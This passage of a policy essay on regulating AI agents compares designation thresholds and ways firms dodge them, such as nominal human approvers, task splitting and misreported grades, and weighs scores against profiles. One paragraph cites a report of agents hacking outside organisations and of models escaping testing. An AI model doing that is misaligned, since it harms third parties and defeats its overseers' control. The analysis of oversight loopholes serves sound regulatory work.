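A firm that meets all the numerical thresholds can still argue that it is not a gatekeeper for a particular service. In 2023, the Commission accepted such arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser. The Commission can also designate a service that does not meet all of them, if it first conducts a market investigation. It did this in 2024 with Apple's iPadOS, which had eleven times the required number of business users but fell slightly short on end users.

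ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, challenged its designation in court. It exceeded the threshold for market value but not the one for EU turnover, and it argued that most of its value came from its business in China. It also described TikTok as a challenger whose users could easily also use other platforms. The EU's General Court ruled against ByteDance in July 2024. It accepted that the company's global value, together with TikTok's many European users, showed its financial strength and its potential to make money from those users. The court also noted that TikTok had grown within a few years to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram in the EU.

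The court found some errors in how the Commission had assessed ByteDance's arguments, but none that changed the result. ByteDance later appealed. The presumption helped the Commission because the dispute was mainly about whether ByteDance had produced strong enough evidence, not whether the Commission had combined the criteria correctly. The AI Act's compute presumption has similar wording and would probably give the Commission a similar advantage. The Commission would not have that advantage in a designation under Annex XIII, where it would itself have to make the case for equivalence.

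### Non-bank financial firms in the United States

American law has a closer parallel to Annex XIII. After the financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The council can place a non-bank financial firm, such as an insurer, under the supervision of the Federal Reserve if the firm's distress or activities could threaten US financial stability. The law lists ten considerations, including leverage and links to other large firms, plus any other risk-related factor the council considers appropriate, but assigns them no weights.

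In 2012, the council published guidance on how it would use this power. It would normally review a firm that had at least $50 billion in assets and met at least one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt. The council would then judge each firm individually. It designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013 and MetLife in 2014.

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington overturned the designation. In its guidance, the council had said it would use some of its criteria to assess how vulnerable a firm was to distress. Collyer found that with MetLife, the council had assumed the firm was already in distress and considered only what would follow, without acknowledging the change. She also found that the council had not properly supported its predictions of damage to the economy and should have considered what the designation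 would cost MetLife.

The government dropped its appeal in 2018, and by the end of that year no firm remained designated under this power. In 2019, the council adopted new guidance that favoured regulating risky activities over designating firms. The guidance also required the council to assess, before designating a firm, how likely the firm was to get into distress and whether the benefits of designation justified the costs. In 2023, the council dropped both requirements. The statute's list of considerations did not change during this time, so an insurer could not have learned from the statute alone which test it would face.

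### What would work for AI agents

Agent developers have no standard reporting like that of banks. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that the AI Office depends partly on providers' own definitions, which are hard to compare, and proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind providers' safety claims.

Relative scores are especially sensitive to such differences. Suppose two developers each run a million agent sessions with 50 tool calls per session. If one reports a million sessions and the other reports 50 million calls, the first appears to have 2 percent of the activity and the second 98 percent. A regulator would need to define a run, an approval and an irreversible action before it could use shares. The EU's Joint Research Centre has started work on measuring models, publishing six outside reports on categorising general-purpose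 models, including one on compute thresholds (JRC, 2025).

Agents also change much faster than banks. The bank scores described on the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* page use data from the end of 2024, but the resulting capital requirements start in January 2027. In Anthropic's data, the longest stretches of work by its coding agent nearly doubled in about three months. The Digital Markets Act's presumption requires three years of user numbers, and a developer may replace its model several times in that period. Case-by-case designation can be slow too. In July 2013, MetLife learned that it had reached the final stage of review. It was designated 17 months after that notice, and the court overturned the designation 32 months after the notice.

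A designation of an AI model should take effect quickly and expire unless the authority renews it. Under the AI Act, a provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons, but the designation continues unless the Commission ends it.

Speed makes it harder to give good reasons, and the MetLife case shows what can happen when an authority doesn't explain how it used its criteria. The Commission could reduce this risk without adopting a formula by publishing examples of profiles it would treat as equivalent to high-impact capabilities, such as a model that can work unsupervised for several days and exploit unknown software flaws. Developers would have some warning, and a court could check whether the Commission had followed its own examples or explained why it departed from them. A weighted score would be easier to check, but the Commission would still have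 to defend the weights.

The authority also has to decide whether to designate a whole firm or particular services. The Basel Committee and the American council designate whole firms. This suits capital requirements, because a bank's capital has to cover losses anywhere in its business. It would also suit duties such as securing an AI developer's computers. Designations under the Digital Markets Act list both a firm and the particular services that make it a gatekeeper, so Apple's duties for iPadOS don't automatically extend to everything it sells.

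Designation under Article 51 applies to models, although autonomy and access to tools depend largely on the deployment. Suppose a developer releases a model without tools, and a customer connects it to a payment system and lets it run without approval. The model is unchanged, but its assessment under point (e) of Annex XIII would now be different. If the Commission designated the model, the developer would have new duties because of the customer's choices, and the designation would also cover every other customer's version.

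Designation can also leave models uncovered before their release. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A model in testing also has no registered users, so the Annex's measures of reach would be zero however much damage it could do.

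Designating deployments would solve the problem with tools, but there are far too many for an office with a few dozen evaluators to assess individually. The office could reserve designation for models, developers and the few services with tens of millions of users. For ordinary deployments, a rule that companies can apply themselves, such as requiring approval for irreversible payments, is more practical.

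## How firms respond to thresholds

When companies can apply a rule themselves, they can also work out how to stay outside it. Suppose a scheme requires extra controls for agents that score 2.5 or more, and an agent scores exactly 2.5. Its developer could make the agent safer, leave it unchanged and misreport a lower grade, or move a risky function into a second agent that gets its own score. Moving the function is a design-around, a change that takes a product outside a rule while the risk stays much the same. The reported score falls in all three cases, so a regulator who sees only the score can't tell what the developer did.

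Economists have studied such responses in car, employment and banking law, where the data are much better than for AI agents.

### Measuring bunching with Japanese cars

If many firms avoid a threshold, an unusually large number end up just on the favourable side of it. Economists call this bunching. They measure it by comparing the actual number of firms or products in that range with an estimate of how many would be there without the threshold.

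Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, did this for cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. Japan set fuel-economy targets in steps, with easier targets for heavier cars. At 1,520 kg, for example, the target fell from 13 to 10.5 kilometres per litre, so a manufacturer could get an easier target for a 1,500 kg car by adding 20 kg. The calculation had four steps:

1. Count the models in each 10 kg band.
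2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts, ignoring the bands at the thresholds.
3. Subtract the curve's value at each threshold from the actual count there.
4. Raise the curve over the lighter bands, because the extra cars must have come from somewhere, and repeat until the totals match.

The data from 2001 to 2008 had about 389 entries at 1,520 kg, 3.75 times the number implied by the curve (about 104).

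When Japan introduced a new set of thresholds in 2009, the clusters moved to the new weights. This shift is hard to explain by anything other than the rule, whereas a cluster at one weight could have another cause, such as a popular body design.

Ito and Sallee estimated that manufacturers had made about 10 percent of models heavier, by 110 kg on average. The change to the cars was real but harmful, because heavier cars use more fuel and endanger other people on the road. By a rough calculation, the added weight cost about $1 billion a year and would lead to about 100 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars. This assumes the heavier models sold as well as the others, because the data count models rather than sales.

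Manufacturers responded partly as the government wanted, by making cars more efficient. From 2009, buyers of a model that met the new target for its weight got a subsidy of about $1,000. Ito and Sallee matched 675 cars from before and after this change. Most ordinary cars that newly qualified had become both heavier and more efficient. Most of the very small "kei" cars that qualified had become more efficient and slightly lighter. The target hardly varied with weight in the kei cars' range, so their manufacturers had little to gain by adding weight.

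### French firms with 49 employees

When French firms reach 50 employees, they must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2012, revised 2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen analysed tax data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50.

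Garicano and colleagues estimated the distribution without the threshold using a power law, a pattern in which the number of firms falls by the same factor each time size doubles. In France, about 3.5 times as many manufacturing firms had 20 employees as had 40. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a power law appears as a straight line. The French line has a bulge just below 50 employees and a dip from 50 to about 58, then continues at the same slope but lower down. They interpreted the lower line as a sign that the duties raise the cost of every worker in larger firms, as a 2.3 percent tax on labour would. They put the total loss at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

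In *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, Gourio and Roys (2014) fitted a different model to the same break and got a much smaller cost. In their model, a firm pays about one year of an average salary when it first reaches 50 employees, and then a payroll tax of only 0.04 percent. Removing the rule would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3 percent if the number of firms stayed the same. Bunching can therefore show that firms respond to a threshold, but the cost inferred from it depends heavily on the model.

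Researchers also dispute whether the firms really stayed small. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated each firm's size from payroll records, using the same definition as the tax form, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared fewer employees than they had rose from about 50 to 70 percent as their real size passed the threshold. Under-reporting by one employee jumped among firms with 50, by two among firms with 51, and so on, which careless record-keeping would not produce.

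Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting mattered much, because employers risked fines and France had 2,190 inspectors. But according to Askenazy and colleagues, a wrong headcount on the tax return leads to no tax penalty, and labour inspectors use other definitions of size. Garicano and colleagues also found that annual hours per worker were about 3.6 percent higher just below the threshold, which suggests that some firms used overtime instead of hiring. Misreporting might explain part of this difference if the calculation used declared headcounts, because a firm with 51 workers that declared 49 would appear to get 4 percent more hours from each.

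The payroll evidence is convincing about the spike, but it does less to undermine the estimate of a 2.3 percent tax. That estimate depends mainly on the lower line above the threshold, and Garicano and colleagues got similar estimates from payroll data.

Askenazy and colleagues also found that compliance tracked declared size. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25 to 60 percent when declared size passed 49, but hardly changed when real size did. The legal threshold applied to real size, but unions and employees could often look up only the declared figure. Similarly, a developer's own grade for its agent's autonomy could determine compliance if nobody else can see what the agent does.

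### Banks at the end of the year

Banks can lower their scores by briefly changing their business instead of misreporting it. The Basel score, which determines how much extra capital the largest banks need, has used balance-sheet figures from the last day of the financial year. A bank just above a threshold can therefore reduce its trading in late December and increase it again in January, a practice known as window-dressing.

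*Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) studied 70 large banks using quarterly data from 2010 to 2022. It compared banks just below a capital threshold, which had the most to gain from a lower score, with banks above a threshold or far from one. Both groups had similar year-end dips in privately traded derivatives before the capital rules took effect in 2016. Afterwards, the dips became much larger among banks just below a threshold.

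This method, called difference-in-differences, separates the effect of the rule from other reasons to trade less in December. For example, if the dip had grown from 2 to 8 percent in the first group and from 2 to 4 percent in the second, the estimated effect of the rule would be 4 percentage points. Naylor and colleagues attributed a reduction of about €30 trillion in the face value of derivatives to the capital rules. That was nearly half of the year-end dip and 3 to 5 percent of the global market. They were more cautious about repos, a form of short-term secured lending, because those results depended more on each bank's type of business.

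The Basel score measures each bank's share of a total, so when some banks window-dress by shrinking their year-end figures, the shares of the rest go up. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022), in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, warned that this could distort the ranking. They also found larger reductions at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust, so the banks that avoid extra capital requirements may be the most flexible rather than the safest.

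In March 2024, the Basel Committee called window-dressing "unacceptable" and proposed using averages over the year. It was considering daily, month-end and quarter-end figures. Suppose a bank has 100 units of an indicator all year but cuts this to 80 for the last five of 250 working days:

| Figures used | Reported amount |
|---|---|
| Year-end only | 80.0 |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 95.0 |
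| Average of twelve month-ends | 98.3 |
| Daily average | 99.6 |

With quarter-end figures, the bank could still report 80 by shrinking four times a year. It would have to stay smaller all year to get the same result with daily figures, but these require more reporting.

Three financial industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that the proposal was not based on robust evidence of window-dressing. The comparison by Naylor and colleagues counters this objection well for derivatives, but less well for repos. The Committee continued the work into 2025, and in May 2026 it was still promising an update later that year.

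### Chips built to fit export limits

Technology companies can design products to fall below a threshold. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that reached limits on both processing performance and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. A chip below either limit was not covered by this rule. Nvidia's A100 chip exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second.

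In October 2023, the US government dropped the limit on data exchange and tightened the ones on processing. It also limited performance relative to the chip's area, to stop buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several smaller ones. Nvidia responded with the H20. It scored 2,368 for processing performance, just under a limit of 2,400 and about 15 percent of the score of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time.

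The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training large models, as the government intended. But running a trained model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory, which the rule didn't limit. The H20 could read about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, so it partly got around the rule.

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and extended the requirement to other chips with similar memory or interconnect speeds. A few months later, it agreed to grant these licences. Under a January 2026 rule, it would consider licence applications case by case for more powerful chips that stayed below limits on both processing performance and memory speed, so a chip designer could no longer qualify by lowering one and raising the other. This rule came more than three years after the first, and each version left room for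 new products just inside its limits.

### Human supervisors who keep a system outside a rule

To stay below a threshold, a firm may name a human supervisor, which can be cheaper than redesigning a chip. California's rules on autonomous vehicles don't cover level 2 cars, which need constant supervision. In December 2016, Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that the cars were not autonomous because a person had to monitor them. California disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars within about a week. In late 2020, Tesla told the same regulator that its system for driving on city streets was level 2, which let customers use it without the permits and reports required for testing autonomous vehicles.

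A firm that keeps its system at level 2 is not necessarily evading the rule. If drivers watch the road, the rule has achieved its purpose. The danger is that drivers stop paying attention while the system is still labeled level 2. In 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the operator, who was supposed to supervise it, was looking at a phone.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, has a similar weakness. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, but the city's rules narrowed this to cases where the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer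 that gives a tool's ranking 40 percent of the weight and an interview 41 may be outside the law, though a small change in the weights would bring it inside.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that theirs didn't count. Outsiders can't tell which, so Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" instead of non-compliance.

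An audit by New York's state comptroller in December 2025 suggests that the city could not distinguish them well either. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency had also received only two complaints in two years, and applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they haven't been told about.

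The EU's Court of Justice closed a similar gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. EU data protection law restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based "solely" on automated processing. SCHUFA scored people on how likely they were to repay a loan, and a bank then decided whether to lend. SCHUFA argued that it made no decision, while the bank could say that its decision was not solely automated. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores.

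Under the SCHUFA judgment, coverage depends on what the human does with the output, not just on whether a human is involved. This makes avoidance harder, but it leaves companies less certain whether they are covered, because "strongly" has no numerical definition. The judgment also applies only to decisions about people that have legal or similarly significant effects, so it would not cover an agent that deletes a company's database.

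### Which levels are easy to change on paper

The same responses are possible for every dimension of an agency profile:

| Dimension | Cheap change that may leave the risk as it was | Change that lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | name an approver who accepts every request | give reviewers enough time, information and power to refuse |
| Efficacy | move the payment tool to a second agent that obeys the first | remove access to payments or cap the amount |
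| Goal complexity | divide a long task among several agents | have someone review the plan and each stage |
| Generality | describe a narrow purpose in the terms of use | block other tasks and test whether the block works |

Autonomy is probably the easiest dimension for a firm to change. The materiality score in *Recursive Governance* puts any agent that needs approval for every action in the least strict tier, however much damage it could do. A company can meet this condition by having one employee approve 2,000 requests in an eight-hour day, or one about every 14 seconds.

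The approval rate doesn't show whether the oversight is real, since a reviewer who accepts 99.9 percent of requests may be supervising a very accurate agent. A better test is to insert harmful requests that are blocked from taking effect even if the reviewer approves them. If the reviewer stops 45 out of 50, the agent's lower autonomy level is justified, and the company has responded to the rule as intended. If the reviewer stops only three, the approval step provides little real oversight.

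Other facts are harder to change without changing the system. A payment provider's records show how much money an agent moved, and a regulator can weigh a delivery robot or measure its top speed. Thresholds based on these facts leave less room for misreporting, though a company can still split payments among several agents.

Bunching is also harder to detect in agency levels than in car weights, because six levels per dimension are too few to fit a smooth curve. A regulator could instead compare grades before and after a rule takes effect. If the share of agents graded 3 for autonomy rose sharply when new duties began at level 4, but the agents' logs showed no more human intervention than before, misreporting would be the likely explanation.

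A cluster of models just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would be hard to detect, although this threshold looks better suited to the method because training compute is a continuous quantity. One reason is that there are few large models. If five would normally fall in the range just below the threshold, about ten would have to appear there before chance became an unlikely explanation, since ten or more would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. Outside estimates of compute are also imprecise. If they can be wrong by a factor of two, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations could be estimated at anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25, which would blur any cluster. Official notifications can't replace these estimates, because developers have to notify the Commission only about models that meet the condition.

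A single model below the threshold is weak evidence that its developer was trying to avoid regulation. DeepSeek-V3 was well below the threshold, but its developer had a strong reason to economise regardless of the law because its access to advanced chips was limited. Stronger evidence would be a developer cutting a planned run from 1.2 × 10^25 operations to 9.9 × 10^24 after the law passed, but only internal documents could show that change.

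### Remedies and what they cost

Duties that increase gradually give firms less reason to stay below any particular threshold. Under the Basel rules, a bank that lowers its score from 232 to 228 moves down one bucket, which cuts its capital requirement by 0.5 percentage points, or $5 billion for a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets. If the requirement rose steadily by 0.5 points for every 100 points of score, the same reduction in score would cut the requirement by only $200 million. But every bank would then gain a little by lowering its score, not just those near a threshold. A regulator can also require more frequent tests as an agent's score rises, but many duties, such as holding a licence, can't increase gradually.

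Averages over time work best against brief changes, such as those that banks make in December. For an agent, a regulator could use the share of actions that a person reviewed over the past month, instead of the settings on the day of an inspection. But averaging delays the result, especially when the period is long. Soulier Avocats' *What are the labor implications of the so-called PACTE Law* describes a French reform from 2019 under which a firm counts as having reached an employee threshold only after five consecutive years at or above it. This keeps a temporary increase in staff from triggering permanent duties. But a firm could restart the count for the 50-employee threshold by dropping to 49 for one year, and a five-year wait would exempt most AI agents for as long as they are in use.

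Counting linked systems together addresses task splitting. Under ARC, the risk framework by Liu and colleagues, a group of agents gets the highest tier of any of its members, so a company can't lower the group's tier by adding harmless agents. But this may not be enough if the risk comes from the combination. An agent with access to one internal system scores 1 for system reach, while an agent with access to several scores 2. Three agents with access to a different internal system each would all score 1, although together they can reach as much as an agent that scores 2. The assessor should therefore also grade the group as if it were one agent.

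It is hard to decide which agents should count as one system. If exchanging any messages is enough to link them, all of a company's software might count as one high-risk system. A narrower test would link two agents only if one can cause the other to act, or pass it data that it could not otherwise get. Liu and colleagues also call for a new assessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or context change. This would catch a company that adds a payment tool after its agent is assigned a tier, but agents that change every week would have to be reassessed every week.

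An anti-avoidance clause lets an authority disregard arrangements made to escape a rule. The EU's Digital Markets Act, for example, prohibits firms from splitting up their services to stay below its user thresholds. Such a clause can cover tricks that nobody foresaw, but the authority may have to prove why a firm chose its structure. A developer might have separated two agents to limit the damage if one is hacked, which is good security practice but also lowers both agents' scores. Firms that fear a wrong accusation might then avoid sensible designs. A published list of acceptable reasons for separating agents would help, though firms would soon learn to cite those reasons even when their aim was to avoid the rule.

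A rule is harder to avoid when it has several triggers and exceeding any one is enough, because a firm has to stay below all of them. The first chip rule did not work this way, since a chip had to reach both limits. Adding triggers also produces more false alarms, because each one adds its own mistakes. A regulator could limit these by adding triggers only for the dimensions that firms can most easily trade against each other. For example, a rule on unsupervised agents could also cover supervised ones that make more than a set number of irreversible payments a day, so that a firm could not escape it just by naming an approver.

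## Reporting the whole profile alongside or instead of a score

A regulator who sees only that an agent's score has fallen can't tell why. If the developer also publishes the level for each dimension, the regulator can see, for example, that autonomy went from 4 to 3 and ask what changed. But a profile takes longer to read than a score, and many readers want only a single grade. Researchers have tested both formats on shoppers and found that a summary works better for some tasks and a breakdown for others.

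### The case for each format

A profile shows which dimensions need attention. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel match each dimension with different safeguards. A highly autonomous agent may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it, while an agent that acts on the physical world needs an assessment of the material harm it could cause. If an agent's goals are so complex that people can't easily judge its work, its developer may need special methods for checking that work. The Waymo car's total of 14 doesn't show which of these safeguards the car needs.

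Readers of a profile can also apply their own weights. A company worried about accidents might give most weight to autonomy and efficacy, while one worried about misuse might care more about generality. A profile shows disagreements between graders that a total can hide. If one grader gives an agent 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, and another gives it 2 and 4, their totals match even though they disagree on both dimensions.

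The main argument for a summary is that people have little time. Nursing Home Compare, a US government website, listed about 20 quality measures for each home, and a home could do well on some and badly on others. In 2008, the government added an overall rating of one to five stars. *Comparison of Consumer Rankings With Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues, 2020) reports that demand then rose for the highest-rated homes and fell for the lowest-rated ones.

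Without an official score, readers will also make their own, perhaps by counting the high levels or adding up all the levels, and may not write down the rule they used. An official score doesn't always prevent this. American hospitals have official star ratings, but several other organisations rate them too, and their results often conflict. *Hospital Rating Organizations' Quality and Patient Safety Scores* calls a single rating system unrealistic and suggests a website that collects the different ratings and helps patients interpret them.

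### Trials of food labels

A risk score is similar to Nutri-Score, a label used in France and other European countries that gives each food one grade from A to E. A profile is similar to Britain's traffic-light label, which gives separate colours for fat, saturated fat, sugar and salt.

The largest trial took place in 60 French supermarkets in 2016. Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues (2020) tested each of four labels in ten shops and used another 20 shops as controls (*Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases*). They put 1.9 million stickers on 1,266 products and analysed about 1.7 million purchases.

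| Label | What it shows | Change in purchases of the healthiest third of products |
|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | one grade, with the full A to E scale visible | up 14% |
| Nutri-Couleurs | a traffic light for each nutrient | up 8% |
| SENS | one coloured pyramid, without the other grades | essentially none |
| Nutri-Repère | a bar for each nutrient, all in one colour | essentially none |

Nutri-Score, one of the two summary labels, came first, but the other did no better than the weaker of the two detailed labels. A label's design therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it gives one grade or several. Surveys in the shops suggested that Nutri-Score worked because it attracted attention and helped people rank products.

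Even Nutri-Score had a small effect. Shoppers bought more of the healthiest products but no fewer of the least healthy ones. The average quality of the labelled food they bought improved by 2.5 percent, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Across the four labels, the effects were on average 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies.

The trial may also have favoured Nutri-Score, because Dubois and colleagues measured food quality with the British formula from which Nutri-Score was adapted. Finkelstein, Ang and colleagues show how much the choice of measure can matter in *A Randomized Controlled Trial Evaluating the Relative Effectiveness* (2019). They had people in Singapore shop three times in an experimental online store, once with Nutri-Score, once with traffic lights and once with neither. Participants had up to a one in three chance of having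 to buy the food in each order.

Nutri-Score labels raised the average Nutri-Score of the food people chose by 0.33 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.02 for traffic-light labels. But the two labels produced similar gains, of 1.09 and 1.16 points, on a broader index of diet quality with a maximum of 90. Only traffic lights, which displayed calories, significantly reduced the calories per serving, by about 20. Showing people a summary score may therefore improve that score more than the outcome people care about.

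Song, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, combined the results of 134 studies. When people ranked products by overall healthiness, their odds of being correct were about 1.6 times as high with Nutri-Score as with traffic lights. But traffic lights were the only label that improved understanding in all four kinds of task (ranking, classifying, estimating and remembering), though people also found them more confusing.

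Song and colleagues also looked at a third kind of label, warnings such as "high in sugar", which discouraged unhealthy choices better than traffic-light labels did. Warnings work much like gates in a risk score, because a food very high in sugar gets the warning however little salt it contains. A company could similarly list, at the top of an agent's report, any gates the agent triggers.

About 95 percent of the studies that Song and colleagues reviewed took place in laboratories, so the effects in shops are less certain. *An Evaluation of the Nutri-Score System*, a critical review, found only three randomised trials of Nutri-Score that measured actual purchases. In one, university cafeteria customers were 10 percent more likely to buy a healthier item when the Nutri-Score was shown, but they also bought more calories.

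### Ratings of nursing homes

Research on nursing homes shows how much a summary depends on whose weights it uses. The official star ratings use weights based on expert advice. Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues derived a second set from the answers to a survey of 4,310 people, mostly relatives of residents. They asked, for example, whether someone would travel an extra 30 minutes to visit a relative in a home where 10 percent fewer residents had pressure ulcers.

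They then applied both sets of weights to the same seven measures for 10,676 homes. The two overall ratings matched for about 42 percent of homes and were within one star of each other for about 83 percent. Fewer than 3 percent of homes got five stars under one set and only one or two under the other. Most families using the experts' stars would therefore have avoided homes they themselves considered terrible, but the stars were less useful for choosing between three-star and four-star homes.

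One way to deal with such differences is to let readers build their own summary. Mukamel, Amin and colleagues (2016), in *Personalizing Nursing Home Compare and the Discharge from Hospitals to Nursing Homes*, tested this with 225 hospital patients about to move to a nursing home. Patients in one group, or their families, got a tablet with an app that explained the quality measures, let them indicate which ones mattered to them and sorted the local homes accordingly. The other group got the usual list of names, addresses and phone numbers.

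The app's users were more satisfied with how they had chosen, and their odds of going to the home with the most official stars in their area were 1.8 times those of patients given the usual list. But the trial can't show that personal weights work better than official ones, because the usual list contained no ratings. The app's users also got help earlier, as soon as doctors had decided on the move. To isolate the effect of the weights, a trial would have to give one group the official stars and the other the app, at the same time and with the same explanations.

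### Expert readers and AI agents

Even professionals who know a field well can struggle to combine many indicators. *Transition from hospital to nursing home* tested 70 discharge planners, who arrange care for patients leaving hospital. Only two failed to pick out the best nursing home from a set of quality data, and eight failed to find the worst. But 59 made a mistake when they had to use several indicators to identify all the homes with above-average care.

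These results probably apply best to security teams with thousands of flaws to sort. Like shoppers, they have only a few seconds for each item, so a summary is useful for a first pass. A risk officer who approves two agents a month can spend an hour on each profile, and a mistake could do far more harm than a shopper's. The trials give little reason to leave out the details for that decision.

There appears to be no comparable trial with AI agents, though one would be fairly cheap to run. A researcher could give 90 risk officers the same 20 agents to assess, showing a third of the officers only scores, a third only profiles and a third both. Some of the agents would have low average scores but one dangerous combination, such as the ability to make payments without approval. The researcher would then count how many of these agents each group caught and how long it took. The group given both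 would be especially interesting because its members might look at the score and ignore the profile.

### What developers publish about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, is the most detailed public collection of agent profiles. It describes 30 widely used agents as they were at the end of 2025, rather than scoring them. Each profile has 45 fields, ranging from the tools an agent can use to whether users can stop it.

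Staufer and colleagues used the same four dimensions as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel to decide which agents to include, and set a minimum for each. To meet the minimum for goal complexity, for example, an agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls reliably without step-by-step instructions. For autonomy, they also recorded a level from 1 to 5, and often needed a range. ChatGPT Agent is rated 2 to 4, and Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, is rated 4 to 5. Perplexity's search product is at level 2 in ordinary use but level 5 in its "deep research" mode, so a single level would be wrong for one of the two modes.

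Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17 percent), and for 135 of the 240 fields on safety (56 percent). They found information in all eight safety fields for Anthropic's Claude Code, but in only one each for the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus. They asked the developers for corrections, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

The index distinguishes "none found" from "none" because a blank doesn't mean that an agent lacks a safeguard. A score can't easily make this distinction. If its designer treats missing information as low risk, developers benefit from withholding it. If the designer treats it as high risk, a safe but poorly documented agent can get the same score as a dangerous one. In a profile, the designer can leave the field blank to show readers that the information is missing.

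The main documents developers publish themselves are system cards, which describe a system's abilities, tests and safeguards. Most cover a model rather than an agent built on it. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific cards for only four of the 30 agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Staufer objects in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers concentrate on the underlying model, although planning, tools and memory also affect how safely an agent behaves.

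In software security, a flaw's CVSS score normally comes with a vector, a short string that records every rating behind the number. Under version 3.1, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet read all of a server's data can score 7.5, and so can one that lets anyone crash the server. The first vector ends in C:H/I:N/A:N, for a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability, and the second ends in C:N/I:N/A:H. A hospital that could survive a leak more easily than an outage can therefore fix the second flaw first. Similarly, a developer could print "A3 E3 GC4 G3" next to an agent's score with almost no extra work.

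### Decision trees that lead straight to an action

A company can also go from a profile to an action without calculating a number. SSVC, the decision-tree method for software flaws mentioned earlier, does this with a few questions. *What is SSVC?*, published by CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines four results: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle and immediate. "Scheduled" means the team fixes the flaw during its regular work, while "immediate" can mean pausing normal operations.

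The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has its own version. According to SecurityWeek, the agency considers whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, how much control they would gain, whether they could automate the attack, and how an attack would affect essential services and people. If the result is "act", the most urgent, senior leaders get involved and the organisation fixes the flaw as soon as possible.

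Each tree has an underlying table with one row for every combination of answers, so teams can see exactly where they disagree. CERT/CC gives the example of a flaw that would have a total technical impact but little or no effect on public safety. One team might schedule the repair, while another does it out of cycle. CERT/CC considers both choices legitimate if each team documents its choice and applies it consistently.

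A simple tree for AI agents might look like this:

| Can it take irreversible actions? | Does a person approve them? | Does it read untrusted content? | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | – | – | checks a sample of its logs every month |
| yes | yes | – | tests the reviewers every three months |
| yes | no | no | caps the size of each action |
| yes | no | yes | stops it until someone approves its actions |

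A developer whose agent is in the last row can see which answers would have to change. The tree doesn't need weights, but somebody still has to choose the questions and the action for each row. It also doesn't rank agents within a row, so if 300 agents end up in the last row, the company needs another rule, possibly a score, to decide which to deal with first.

### Why radar charts mislead

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw each profile as a radar chart, with one axis for each dimension and lines joining the four levels into a quadrangle. Readers naturally compare the sizes of such shapes, so the area becomes an unofficial score. With four axes at right angles, the area is:

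area = ½ × (a + c) × (b + d)

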